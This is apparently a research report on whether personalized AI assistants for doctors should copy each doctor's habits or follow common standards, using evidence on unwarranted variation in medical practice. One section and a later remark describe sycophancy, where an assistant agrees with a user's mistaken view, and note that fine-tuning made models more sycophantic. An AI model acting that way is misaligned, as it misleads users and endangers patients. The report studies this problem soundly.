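# Should personalized AI follow a user's habits or a common standard? Evidence from variation in medical practice

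## Unwarranted variation and how a personalized assistant would learn it

Personalizing an AI system means using information about the user to change its output. A personalized assistant for doctors might learn which tests a doctor orders, which drugs she prescribes and how she words her notes, and then suggest the same things for her next patient. Much of this is simply convenient. It becomes a problem when people in the same job treat the same case differently for no good reason, because an assistant that learns from each person's habits will also recommend that person's errors.

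Researchers have measured such differences among doctors since the 1930s, which makes medicine a good place to study the problem. They call the troubling part unwarranted variation, meaning differences in practice that patients' illness, patients' preferences and the evidence do not explain. A doctor's habit is the pattern in how she has handled past cases, whether or not she would defend it. A common standard is a rule or benchmark for everyone doing the task, such as a clinical guideline or the practice of top performers.

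### How researchers found the variation

In 1938 the British physician J. Alison Glover compared how often schoolchildren in different parts of England had their tonsils out. The rate was 5.7 per 100 children in Blyth, 3.1 in Oxford, 2.2 in London and 1.0 in Cambridge (reproduced in Goodman 2019, *The Impact of Regional Health Services Research on Health and Health Care*). The recorded number of tonsillectomies among public elementary schoolchildren in England and Wales also varied, from 42,004 in 1919 to 110,239 in 1931 and 73,259 in 1934, and no change in children's health accounted for the rise. Glover could find no explanation except differences in medical opinion about when to operate.

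The modern field began with a study in Vermont, where John Wennberg, a physician trained in epidemiology, ran a federal program to bring the newest treatments to every community. He first measured what care Vermonters already got, expecting to find places that got too little. He and the epidemiologist Alan Gittelsohn grouped the state's towns into 13 hospital service areas, according to which hospital the residents used most, and calculated rates per head for each area from discharge records, surveys and insurance claims. Bronner and Goodman (2022) recount in *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care* that the two men found large differences in admissions, operations, resources and spending within a small, rural state whose population was much the same everywhere. Wennberg and Gittelsohn (1973), in *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery*, took the differences in use as a sign of "considerable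 uncertainty about the effectiveness" of the services.

Tonsillectomy rates again differed strikingly. In Waterbury, 20% of children had had their tonsils removed by age 15. In nearby Stowe, the share was at least three times as high, at 60% according to Brownlee's *From Pariah to Pioneer* and 70% according to Mahar's *Braveheart*. Wennberg's own children went to school in Waterbury, and Mahar writes that they would have gone to school in Stowe if the family had lived about a hundred yards farther north. Wennberg had to wonder whether his children were getting too little surgery or their neighbors too much. A woman's chance of a hysterectomy varied fourfold from place to place.

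A comparison of rates can show that they cannot all be right for similar populations, but not which of them is wrong, or whether they all are. *Sociodemographic associations of geographic variation in paediatric tonsillectomy and adenoidectomy* acknowledges that small-area studies in general have this limit. Wennberg and Gittelsohn did, however, drop the assumption that the problem lay in the low-rate towns. According to *Discovering the epidemic of overtreatment*, a guest column in the student newspaper The Kent Stater, their paper ended by calling the possibility of too much care "as strong as the possibility of not enough."

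Before calling variation unwarranted, researchers have to rule out legitimate explanations for it. The most obvious is that some places have sicker patients, which statisticians can partly adjust for. In a study of newborns in Texas, Goodman and his colleagues adjusted each region's days of special care for the babies' health risks, and the regions still differed. If every region had handled late preterm single births as Houston did, the state would have used 14,852 fewer days of special care a year. Another possible explanation is that places that provide more care get better results. Bronner and Goodman report that in Vermont, age-adjusted mortality, a crude measure of results, was no better in the areas with more resources and higher spending.

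Two later developments strengthened the case that many tonsillectomies were unnecessary. After seeing the data, physicians in Morrisville, Vermont, changed their procedures to guard against them. Brownlee reports that the tonsillectomy rate then fell from about 60% to less than 10%, and Goodman describes such reductions as free of adverse effects. In 1984, more than a decade after the Vermont data, a randomized trial tested tonsillectomy in 91 children with severe recurrent throat infections, roughly the worst-affected tenth of those referred for surgery. The operation prevented 1.2 sore throats per child per year. Surgeons had for decades also operated on children with milder illness, who stood to gain less.

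This evidence does not prove that every departure from the average is an error. Adjustment accounts only for what was recorded, so the remaining variation may partly reflect good reasons that were not. These reasons are private information, meaning what the practitioner can observe about a case but is missing from the record, the guideline or the model. It is hard to determine empirically how much of the remaining variation reflects private information and how much reflects mistakes.

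The variation has also persisted. *Sociodemographic associations of geographic variation in paediatric tonsillectomy and adenoidectomy* cites a 2015 Australian government report that found a 6.5-fold spread between areas in children's tonsillectomy rates. *Attributing practice variation by its sources*, a Dutch study of treatment for varicose veins, notes that researchers have found unwarranted variation among individual doctors of similar expertise as well as among hospitals and regions. Variation among individuals is the kind that matters for a personalized assistant, because the assistant learns from one person.

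Doctors mostly cannot see this variation because they see only their own patients. When Wennberg compared hospitals in Boston and New Haven in the 1980s, Boston physicians were using twice as many resources on their patients, and Brownlee reports that the physicians did not know their intensity of care differed. The variation appears only when someone compares many doctors' records, and an assistant that learns from one doctor's record cannot make that comparison.

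### Three kinds of care

Wennberg sorted care into three categories, because the right rate of treatment means something different in each.

Effective care is treatment whose benefits far outweigh its risks. Aspirin after a heart attack is a standard example. *Time to tackle unwarranted variations in practice* (Wennberg, 2011) defines the right rate of effective care as 100% of the patients who need it according to evidence-based guidelines, and unwarranted variation here generally means underuse. If a doctor often forgets to prescribe aspirin, it will often be missing from the doctor's records, and an assistant that has learned to continue those records will tend to leave it out too.

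Preference-sensitive care has more than one reasonable option, and the patient's values should decide between them. The category grew out of work on men with enlarged prostates. Bronner and Goodman describe two theories that Wennberg's group found among physicians in Maine. Some believed in operating early to prevent worse trouble later. Others saw surgery as a way to relieve symptoms and improve daily life, and wanted to avoid it where it might be unnecessary. Patients usually followed their urologist's recommendation. Research in the late 1980s showed that the operation made urination easier but caused incontinence and sexual dysfunction far more often than the profession had realized. Goodman and Goodman (2017), in *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation*, add that patients' preferences, on average, favored fewer operations than surgeons were performing. The right rate for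 preference-sensitive care is whatever well-informed patients would choose, so it may differ from place to place. An assistant trained on a urologist's past operations would learn that urologist's theory of when to operate, mixed to an unknown degree with the patients' wishes.

Supply-sensitive care is care whose frequency depends on available capacity. Goodman and Goodman use the example of congestive heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid builds up. When a patient arrives in worsening condition, the doctor can either step up treatment at home with close monitoring or admit the patient to the hospital. Doctors who know the guidelines well still disagree about such cases. They admit patients more readily where there are more beds, without noticing this influence. They would probably each give a clinical reason for the admission. If an assistant learned from their admissions,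 the local bed supply would influence its advice, but the assistant would present that advice as clinical judgment.

Some care varies very little. Nearly everyone who breaks a hip gets a diagnosis and an operation, so the rate of hip surgery closely follows the rate of hip fractures. Goodman and Goodman attribute this to professional certainty about both the diagnosis and the need to treat. Personalizing the decision to operate would neither help nor harm, because surgeons all make the same decision. An assistant could adapt most noticeably to its user on decisions where users differ, which are also the decisions where unwarranted variation can be large.

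### Three ways to personalize an assistant

In *It's (Getting) Personal*, Sampson and Bogen (2025) survey the methods developers use to personalize AI. This report groups them into three types, which use a user's past behavior in different ways.

The simplest method is for the developer to add a profile of the user to the prompt, the text from which a language model produces its answer. Sometimes the user writes the profile. Anthropic, for instance, invites users to state preferences that its assistant Claude should consider. Such a profile contains what the user says about herself and may contain nothing about what she does. Other profiles come from a second model that condenses her behavior, including her corrections to the assistant's work, into a summary or a string of numbers. Sampson and Bogen point out that it can be hard to determine which characteristics this kind of summary has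 captured. A line such as "treats respiratory infections early" could appear in a profile without the doctor ever having said it, and would read like a considered preference.

A system with retrieved memory stores past conversations, documents or cases outside the model. It searches them for items close in meaning to each new request and adds those to the prompt. So a doctor who asks about a patient with a cough and a runny nose may get an answer based on her last ten such patients and what she ordered for them. The prompt then contains her individual decisions, including any errors, rather than the generalization a profile would provide. Retrieval can also use other material. Sampson and Bogen mention workplace assistants that draw on an organization's documents, and a hospital could store its guidelines in the same way.

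The third method, fine-tuning, changes the model itself. Developers continue training the model on the user's data, adjusting its internal numbers until its output resembles those examples. The model learns a statistical tendency from the whole record, so it contains no single case or sentence that the user could look up and delete. Stored memories are easier to inspect, and OpenAI lets ChatGPT users read and delete theirs. In 2025, Sampson and Bogen found that developers mostly fine-tuned models for groups of users or whole fields, including health care, and described fine-tuning on one person's history as conceivable.

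All three methods can carry over both harmless preferences and bad habits. The choice of method affects how easily someone can find and remove a habit, but none of them by itself distinguishes a doctor's note-writing style from her threshold for prescribing.

### Copying a habit is not the same as flattery

Discussions of AI systems that adapt too readily to their users usually concern sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. For example, a doctor writes that her patient's cold surely needs an antibiotic, and the assistant agrees, though it would have advised against one if she had asked neutrally. A researcher can test for sycophancy by changing the opinion in the question, keeping the facts the same, and seeing whether the answer changes.

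The assistant can copy the doctor's habit even if she has never said anything in favor of antibiotics. She may believe that she prescribes few of them and sincerely endorse the guideline. The assistant still suggests the drug before she has expressed a view, because an antibiotic usually came next in her record.

Sycophancy and copying habits can even conflict. Suppose the doctor says she wants to cut down on antibiotics. A sycophantic assistant will praise the plan, while an assistant that predicts her orders from her record will keep proposing antibiotics until her orders change. Training a model to contradict its user's stated errors may therefore not stop it from copying errors the user has never stated.

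### The case of Dr A

An example with invented numbers shows how the copying happens. Doctors in a region prescribe antibiotics for 30% of uncomplicated colds on average, while Dr A prescribes them for 70%. The warranted rate, meaning the share of these patients who have a good reason to get the drug, is 5%. This is an inverted case of what Wennberg calls effective care. The evidence is clear, but the right rate is close to zero and the error is overuse.

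A developer now builds an assistant for Dr A and scores it on how often its suggestion matches her next order. Suppose first that the assistant cannot tell one cold from another. If it suggests antibiotics in a share *q* of cases, the chance of a match is

0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*.

The result grows with *q*, so the best score is 70%, at *q* = 1, where the assistant suggests antibiotics for every cold. Under this scoring rule, the assistant suggests antibiotics more often than Dr A orders them, because a system that must commit to one guess does best by always guessing the more common order.

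If the assistant can learn which patients Dr A tends to treat (such as those who come on a Friday or ask for something stronger), it can match her decisions even more closely, and its rate of suggestions will fall toward her prescribing rate. The table compares four possible assistants on 100 of her patients. We assume that Dr A treats the five patients who need the drug, so 65 of her 70 prescriptions are unnecessary.

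| Assistant | Suggests antibiotics | Matches Dr A's order | Matches what the patient needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always suggests antibiotics | 100 | 70 | 5 |
| Copies Dr A perfectly | 70 | 100 | 35 |
| Never suggests antibiotics | 0 | 30 | 95 |
| Suggests them only where warranted | 5 | 35 | 100 |

The assistant that is right about every patient scores 35, half the crudest imitator's score. A developer who chose among the four by score would reject the accurate assistant and keep the perfect copy, which is wrong about 65 patients in 100.

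Scoring the assistant on probabilities instead of single guesses removes the overshoot, because the best forecast is then Dr A's own prescribing rate, but it still rewards the assistant for reproducing her error. Suppose the assistant states a probability that she will prescribe, and the penalty is the squared distance between that probability and what she does (1 if she prescribes, 0 if not). Forecasting her own rate of 70% every time gives an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the regional average of 30% and 0.63 for the warranted 5%.

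Nobody could discover the error from these scores, because neither calculation includes the warranted rate of 5%. Suppose a Dr B also prescribes an antibiotic for 70% of the patients she records as having colds, but 70% of those patients really do need it, for some reason that the record omits. Her assistant would learn the same behavior as Dr A's and get the same scores. Collecting more data would not distinguish the two doctors, since a longer record would only estimate the 70% more precisely. Dr A cannot count on her patients to correct her either, because most colds clear up without treatment and nearly everyone she gives an antibiotic to will soon feel better.

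Information from outside Dr A's record is therefore necessary, and the easiest kind to get is what her colleagues do. An assistant that brought her prescribing down to the regional average, while she still treated the five patients who need the drug, would eliminate 40 of her 65 unnecessary prescriptions. The other 25 would remain because the average doctor in this example also overprescribes, at six times the warranted rate. A guideline might do better than the average if it is sound and fits the patient.

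Dr A's record is still worth using, because besides her antibiotic orders it shows how she likes her notes laid out and which of two equivalent drugs she tries first. In a few of those 70 cases, she may also have heard something in the patient's chest that she didn't record. A system that learns by predicting what she does next treats all of these as the same kind of pattern. This leaves the question of which parts of a user's record an assistant should follow.

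## The case for following the user's own practice

The simplest answer is that the assistant should follow all of the user's own practice. On this view, a doctor knows her patients and her work better than any developer or guideline committee does, so her past decisions are the best guide to what she needs next. When she departs from a guideline, she probably has a reason.

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general case for adapting AI to individuals. It covers language models for every purpose and discusses medicine only briefly. Alignment means shaping a model's behavior to fit human values or preferences. Developers have mostly done this once for everyone, typically using feedback from fewer than 100 people working under their instructions. Kirk and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker." They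 compare the resulting model to an off-the-shelf suit, which fits people of average build best, and a personalized model to a suit made to measure.

A language model writes by estimating the probability of each possible next word from the words before it. Under personalized alignment, the estimate also depends on who is asking, so two doctors could ask the same question about the same patient and get different answers.

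Whether personalization helps a user depends on what the model has learned about her. Kirk and colleagues expect it to learn her preferences for the length, tone and complexity of writing, and facts about her situation, such as which country's laws apply to her. A doctor's threshold for prescribing antibiotics is different from both because it is a judgment about patients, and that judgment can be wrong.

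Kirk and colleagues also propose three tiers of limits. The law forbids some outputs, such as incitement to genocide, whatever the user wants. Within the law, each organization that provides a model sets its own rules. Users may adapt whatever those rules leave open, such as the reading level or what the system remembers. Prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold is legal, so under this scheme the developer, or perhaps the hospital, would decide whether an assistant may learn to suggest one. Kirk and colleagues do not claim that personalization gives people what they would endorse on reflection, and they are especially cautious when a system infers preferences from behavior, as an assistant trained on Dr A's orders does.

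### Why a doctor's habits might deserve trust

One argument for following the user's own practice is that the user may have information the common standard leaves out. A doctor may notice that a patient is frailer than his chart suggests, or remember that a drug once made the patient dizzy. The economist Charles Manski has argued formally that a clinician who observes more than the guideline covers, and judges the odds correctly, can do at least as well as one who follows the guideline.

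*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it in 742 of 1,243 cases, or 60%. Some wrote that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug, which is a good reason to ignore the alert. But in 650 of the 742 overrides, the reason the doctor chose was a plan to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Those doctors could find out things that the software could not, but most of them were not yet claiming to know that the recommendation was wrong. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating an override as a sign of unsafe care, since it may reflect a known exception or a justified decision, but some overrides may reflect neither.

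Another argument is that doctors stop listening to a tool that keeps contradicting them. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, doctors override 49% to 96% of drug interaction warnings, depending on the health system. At one large academic hospital, a new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew and redesigned the system. A sound guideline does no good if the doctor dismisses it unread, so an assistant that defers to her on most things may have more influence when it objects.

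The hospital solved its problem without personalization, however. It made the alert criteria more selective for everyone, which cut alerts by 75% and made doctors more willing to accept them. Other developers have tried to learn from the overrides. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* describes a model that predicted with 91–96% accuracy which alerts doctors would override, so that the system could stop showing them. That accuracy measures only agreement with past behavior. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that overriding can become automatic, so that doctors miss true warnings as well. A filter trained on such overrides would hide those true warnings too. Filters that learn each prescriber's own responses have so far been shown only to be feasible at single sites, according to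 *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*.

A common standard also fits some users badly. A doctor in a remote clinic, hours from the nearest laboratory, may have to treat a suspected illness without the test a city doctor would wait for. An assistant built around the typical doctor would keep telling her to wait. General chatbots already show how uniform a shared default can be. In *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues asked people to put the same questions to their own chatbot accounts. When they asked which cuisines to try, ChatGPT recommended both Italian and Mexican to 378 of 387 people, and Ethiopian to four.

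How much people want personalization depends on the question, though. In a separate survey of 1,200 people by the same researchers, participants wanted it for 48% of subjective questions and 34% of objective ones. When asked to write instructions for a chatbot, 22% told it not to personalize work topics, while 9% wanted personalization only for work. Many users seem to accept a common answer when they think a question has a right one.

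It is also unclear how much fitting a model to each person adds. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI responses two years earlier. The researchers fine-tuned one model to reflect each person's own ratings and another on everyone's ratings pooled. Participants talked with both of these, a generic model, and a model with a profile of the user in its prompt, without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, they rated the individually tuned model 5.8 points above the generic one and the pooled model 4.3 points above it. The pooled model therefore achieved about three-quarters of the gain without individual tuning. The model with the profile scored 3.6 points below the generic one, largely because its answers were shorter.

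These figures are averages, but the argument is about unusual users, who might gain much more than 1.5 points from individual tuning. However, the ratings only measure what people liked, and fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic. This kind of experiment cannot show whether a doctor's unusual habits suit unusual patients or are mistakes.

The last argument concerns rights more than accuracy. The doctor signs the order and answers for it if the patient comes to harm, so the decision should be hers. The World Medical Association (2018), a federation of national medical associations, declares that doctors should have "the freedom to exercise their professional judgment" without undue outside influence. It regards this freedom as a privilege of doctors that also benefits patients, because it is essential to good care. The association accepted in its 2008 announcement of the original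 declaration, *Doctors’ Clinical Independence Essential to High Quality Medical Care*, that doctors must also consider the health system and its resources.

This is a good reason to leave the final decision to the doctor. It is a weaker reason for an assistant to base its suggestions on her past decisions, because she can refuse any suggestion she disagrees with. If the goal is to respect her autonomy, the assistant could ask her what she wants instead of inferring it. Participants in PRISM-X seemed to prefer being asked. On a 100-point scale of acceptability, they gave an average of 74 to methods that rely on users' explicit statements or ratings, and 53 to methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or demographics.

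### Tools that predict what a doctor would do

Developers had built medical software on this idea before chatbots became common. *ClinicNet* (Wang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) trained a neural network on the records of 57,624 patients treated at Stanford's hospital between 2008 and 2014. The network used everything recorded about a patient so far to predict which of 1,639 possible orders, such as drugs and lab tests, a doctor would place in the next 24 hours. The aim was to offer those orders before the doctor had to search for them.

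The researchers compared ClinicNet with the hospital's order sets, which are checklists that committees write for common situations such as admission for pneumonia. They set both to find about 47% of the orders doctors actually placed. At that level, doctors placed 32% of the orders ClinicNet suggested, about twice the 15% for the checklists.

But precision here means agreement with the doctor, so the score has the same flaw as the one for Dr A's assistant. A checklist lost precision whenever it included a useful drug that the doctor forgot. Wang, Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that doctors make mistakes, so their orders are "not a true gold standard." They considered having experts vet the decisions or taking patients' outcomes into account, but judged this largely infeasible with so much data. They also trained ClinicNet on all the hospital's doctors together, so it adapted to the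 patient and not to the individual doctor. Training on Dr A's colleagues as well would have diluted her habit, but any habit they all shared would have remained.

More recent systems do adapt to the individual, and researchers have often tried them in radiology. A radiologist's report lists the findings from a scan and ends with an "impression," a short summary of what the findings mean. Other doctors rely on this summary when choosing treatment. Radiologists write impressions in noticeably different ways, and writing them takes time.

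Tie, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models*, trained models on reports by 65 physicians and added a code to each report to identify its author. In the examples they compared, changing the code changed the length, detail and phrasing of the impression while the diagnoses stayed similar, which is roughly what a supporter of personalization would hope for.

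The researchers chose their best model using automatic measures of how closely its text resembled the original impressions. Three physicians then scored drafts from 1 to 5, with higher scores for drafts that needed fewer changes before use. Drafts in the physician's own style averaged 4.08, about the same as impressions by colleagues (4.03) and well below the physician's own originals (4.75), so the score partly reflected taste as well as quality. Physicians marked their colleagues' impressions down mainly for poor organization and unnecessary additions. They marked the model's drafts down for factual errors and unsuitable recommendations, which matching their style did not prevent. The study did not include drafts from a model without the author codes, so it cannot show how much personalization helped.

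*Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested a custom system against a generic model, GPT-4.1. Rad AI, which makes the custom system and employs some of the researchers, had fine-tuned it on two to five years of reports from each of four radiologists. For 200 CT scans of cancer patients, doctors compared impressions from the two models and the radiologists' originals without knowing which was which. The four radiologists chose the custom version over the generic one by 40 percentage points.

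Three other radiologists also preferred the custom impressions, by 30 points, although nobody had tuned the system to them. Much of the appeal must therefore have come from something other than a match with the individual radiologist, most likely brevity. The custom impressions averaged 34 words and the generic ones 75, and both groups of radiologists rated the two almost equally correct. The oncologists, who represented the doctors who act on such reports, had no significant preference and found the generic impressions slightly clearer.

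These ratings come closer to measuring quality of care than ClinicNet's score does, since the doctors judged correctness and possible harm. But the ratings did not measure what happened to patients, and doctors who rated the same impressions for correctness agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Phadke and colleagues think the disagreement probably reflects "legitimate differences in clinical judgment." That may be so, but mistakes by some raters would also produce disagreement. Most impressions also scored near the maximum, which left little real variation for the raters to agree on.

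Other developers have relied mainly on automatic scores. Sun, Leong and Li (2025), in *Coarse-to-Fine Personalized LLM Impressions for Streamlined Radiology Reports*, compared three models on ten reports. They measured how much each model's wording overlapped with past impressions, and whether its statements followed from the findings. The second measure can catch an invented tumor, but not a radiologist's habit of recommending needless follow-up scans. Li, Renner and colleagues (2026), in *Corpus Characterization and Inverse Constitutional Fine-Tuning for Style-Aware Radiology Reports*, scored their system only on overlapping wording, which they say is evidence of style, not clinical accuracy. They taught the system the conventions that radiologists share and deliberately left out individual quirks.

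### Does personalization make an assistant more useful to people?

Part of the practical case is that people find an assistant more helpful once it knows them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this in a randomized experiment, *Tailored to you*. For five days in a row, 992 people talked with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes about their relationships. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long survey the participant had filled in beforehand, and the third's had no personal information.

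Both personalized groups rated their chatbot as much more tailored to them than the control group did. All three groups found the chatbot more useful and felt closer to it as the days went by, but neither rating rose significantly faster with personalization. After the first session, people in the personalized groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so its memory cannot explain this. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions to personalize may have changed how the chatbot talked.

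This result weakens the claim that people come to like an assistant because it is personalized. If satisfaction rose over the first week of a personalized product, a developer could easily credit the personalization, even though satisfaction might have risen as much with a generic one. The researchers designed the experiment to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it may have missed smaller benefits from personalization.

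The experiment does not undermine most of the case for following a doctor's practice. The participants were members of the public seeking advice about their relationships, and nobody measured whether the advice was good. Their chatbots knew facts about them but had not learned how they did a job, so the experiment could not show whether a radiologist saves time when a draft is already written in her style. The control chatbot also did not hold anyone to a standard they disagreed with, which is supposedly what makes doctors abandon a tool. The arguments from private information and from responsibility do not depend on how useful an assistant feels.

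### What the view has to assume

The argument from private information supports deferring to what the doctor decides today, when she has the patient in front of her. It gives less support to copying her past decisions, because the assistant never had the information that justified them. Dr B's assistant can learn that she prescribes often, but it cannot see her unrecorded reasons for prescribing, either in past patients or in the next one.

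That can still be worth knowing if enough doctors are like Dr B. Suppose an assistant cannot tell one cold from another, so it must suggest antibiotics either for all of a doctor's patients or for none. Suggesting them for all is right for 70 in 100 of Dr B's patients but only 5 in 100 of Dr A's. Suggesting them for none is right for 30 of Dr B's and 95 of Dr A's. If a share *s* of the doctors who prescribe at this rate resemble Dr B and the rest resemble Dr A, following the habit is right more often when

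5 + 65*s* > 95 − 65*s*,

which means that *s* must be above about 69%. The threshold would be lower if missing a needed antibiotic did more harm than giving an unneeded one.

Preferences can also justify a habit, whether they are the patients' or the doctor's own, such as how she likes to write her notes. The case for following a doctor's whole record has to assume that most of her habits reflect knowledge or legitimate preference, not just that some of her departures from the standard have good reasons.

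## The case for holding to a common standard

If two equally informed doctors treat the same case differently, and the case has one best answer, at least one of them is wrong. If each has an assistant that copies her, the assistants will disagree too, and at least one will give bad advice. Advocates of a common standard therefore argue that an assistant should recommend the same treatment for the same case whoever is asking, based on the best available evidence.

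The case for a common standard is most persuasive for effective care, such as aspirin after a heart attack. It is weaker when a doctor has private information that could justify different treatment, or when care is preference-sensitive and may have no single best answer. Its supporters can still let an assistant learn how a doctor likes her notes laid out.

### Bias and noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the argument in their book *Noise*. When several people judge the same thing, bias is their average error, and noise is the scatter of their judgments around their own average. In an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman gives the relation between the two:

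mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Suppose five doctors each choose a dose for the same patient, whose best dose is 50 mg. They choose 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 mg. Their average is 60 mg, so the bias is 10 and its square is 100. The doses differ from that average by −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, and the squares of these differences average 200, which is the noise squared. The doses differ from the best dose by −10, 0, 10, 20 and 30, and the squares of these errors average 300, which is the sum of the squared bias and the squared noise.

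An assistant that suggests each doctor's usual dose leaves all of this error in place. The table compares it with assistants that suggest one dose to every doctor, assuming the doctors accept the suggestions.

| Suggested dose | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doctor's usual dose | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| 60 mg for everyone | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 50 mg for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
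| 75 mg for everyone | 625 | 0 | 625 |

A common dose beats the doctors' own choices on average if its squared error is below 300, which means it is within about 17 mg of the best dose. A standard can therefore be wrong and still help, but one further off than that does more harm than the disagreement it replaces. Even a standard that helps on average can make some doctors' choices worse, as when an assistant recommends 60 mg to a doctor who would have chosen 50 mg.

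Suppose the best dose differs among patients whose records look the same, and the doctors can see these differences and adjust for them perfectly. Their mean squared error is still 300, because each doctor keeps her tendency to go high or low. A fixed dose of 60 mg now has an error of 100 plus the variance of the best dose, so it does worse than the doctors once that variance exceeds 200, which equals the doctors' noise. The choice between habit and standard therefore depends partly on whether the hidden variation among patients is larger than the unjustified variation among doctors.

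A doctor also varies from day to day, and personalization can reduce this variation because an assistant trained on her record learns her usual dose. But the assistant preserves the gap between her usual dose and 50 mg, and Kahneman told Nesterak that he and his co-authors were mainly interested in noise of this kind, the differences between people.

To measure noise, they recommend a noise audit, in which an organization gives the same realistic case to several employees who do the same job. The audit works even if nobody knows the right answer. Because everyone reads the same description, private information cannot explain differences in their judgments. Comparisons of real patients, like Wennberg's, cannot rule out that explanation as reliably. At one insurance company, executives expected their underwriters' judgments to vary by about 10%, but they varied by about 55%.

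Kahneman suggests using a rule for simple judgments. He credits the Apgar score, which rates newborns on signs such as heart rate and breathing, with almost completely removing noise among physicians. In *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) also recommend guidelines like those in medicine, which they expect to make decisions "better and more uniform." Any rule that people follow will make their decisions more uniform, but whether those decisions are better depends on how good the rule is.

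### How experts write and grade guidelines

Medical societies and health authorities write most clinical guidelines. A panel chooses questions, such as whether a drug prevents strokes in people with high blood pressure. Reviewers search for the relevant studies and judge their quality. The panel then weighs benefits against harms and writes recommendations.

Under GRADE, a widely used system, the panel rates its certainty in the evidence from high to very low and grades its recommendation as strong or weak. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low, and the panel lowers the rating for problems such as inconsistent results. A strong recommendation suits nearly every eligible patient, while a weak one means that well-informed patients might reasonably choose differently, as they do in preference-sensitive care.

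Real guidelines are less consistent. *Are Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Accounting for Adults With Multiple Chronic Diseases?* appraised 18 guidelines, and only half scored at least 50% in every area of a standard quality checklist. The guidelines also defined their levels of evidence differently, so the same grade could mean different things. Where good trials are lacking, panels rely on agreement among experts. In *Clinical indicators for common paediatric conditions*, researchers turned 121 guidelines into a list of items for checking children's care, and 76% of the items came from recommendations based on such agreement.

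To find out whether doctors follow guidelines, researchers turn recommendations into indicators, which are yes-or-no questions about a patient's record. One example is whether the doctor prescribed a steroid for a patient hospitalized with asthma. For *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States*, McGlynn, Asch and colleagues (2003) had staff physicians propose indicators from national guidelines and the medical literature. Four panels of nine experts rated each indicator's validity from 1 to 9, and the researchers kept those with a median rating of at least 7.

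Hibbert, Molloy and colleagues (2024) narrowed 5,609 recommendations to 236 indicators for *The quality of care delivered to residents in long-term care in Australia*. They discarded recommendations with tentative wording such as "may" or "could" so that a care home could not score badly just for ignoring mild suggestions. Runciman, Hunt and colleagues (2012) had more trouble finding experts to judge the indicators for *CareTrack*. Only 45 of the 319 experts they invited replied, and none of the 69 invited as general practitioners did, although general practices later supplied about two-thirds of the study's encounters.

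### How far practice falls short

Guideline adherence is the share of eligible cases in which someone took the recommended action. McGlynn and colleagues telephoned a random sample of adults in 12 American metropolitan areas, got permission to copy their medical records, and had trained nurses check two years of care against indicators of recommended care. The patients had received 54.9% of the recommended care. Among heart attack patients who were suitable for aspirin, 61% got it. Adherence was lowest, at 18.3%, for counseling, such as advising smokers with lung disease to quit.

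The Australian CareTrack studies adapted this method. The table shows the American study, the first CareTrack study and the most recent one, by Hibbert and colleagues, which covers long-term care homes.

| Study | Patients | Indicators | Overall adherence | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGlynn and colleagues: US adults, late 1990s | 6,712 | 439 | 54.9% | Alcohol dependence, 10.5% | Cataract, 78.7% |
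| Runciman and colleagues: Australian adults, 2009–10 | 1,154 | 522 | 57% | Alcohol dependence, 13% | Coronary artery disease, 90% |
| Hibbert and colleagues: Australian care home residents, 2021 | 294 | 236 | 53.2% | Depression, 12.2% | Bladder and bowel care, 81.3% |

*Guideline adherence in the management of head injury in Australian children* reports that care for Australian children in 2012 and 2013 followed guidelines 59.8% of the time across 17 conditions. Macquarie University's *Australian children receive healthcare in line with guidelines 60 per cent* (2018) reports that adherence ranged from 88.8% for autism to 43.5% for tonsillitis, whose treatment had puzzled Glover 80 years earlier. Adherence was 53.2% for upper respiratory infections, which include colds.

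These studies differed in their patients and research questions, so they cannot establish a trend. Some care may well have improved. Runciman and colleagues found 75% adherence for a routine diabetes blood test, compared with 24% in the American study a decade earlier.

For a personalized assistant, the spread between providers matters more than the average. Runciman and colleagues found that adherence ranged from 32% to 86% among 39 practices, hospitals and other providers with more than 300 eligible encounters each. Adherence in the care homes ranged from 34.1% to 66.4%. Part of this spread may reflect differences in the conditions that providers treated. But an assistant that continued the pattern in the lowest-scoring provider's records would leave out most of the recommended care.

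### What the studies count as a failure

Reviewers count recommended care as not given if the patient's record doesn't mention it. In McGlynn's study, charts showed flu vaccinations for 15% of elderly patients, but 85% said they had had one. An assistant trained only on such charts would learn that flu vaccination was rare. The researchers used patients' own answers for some items like this, and they estimated that other ways of collecting data might have raised the overall score by up to 10 points. Even then, about a third of recommended care would have been missing.

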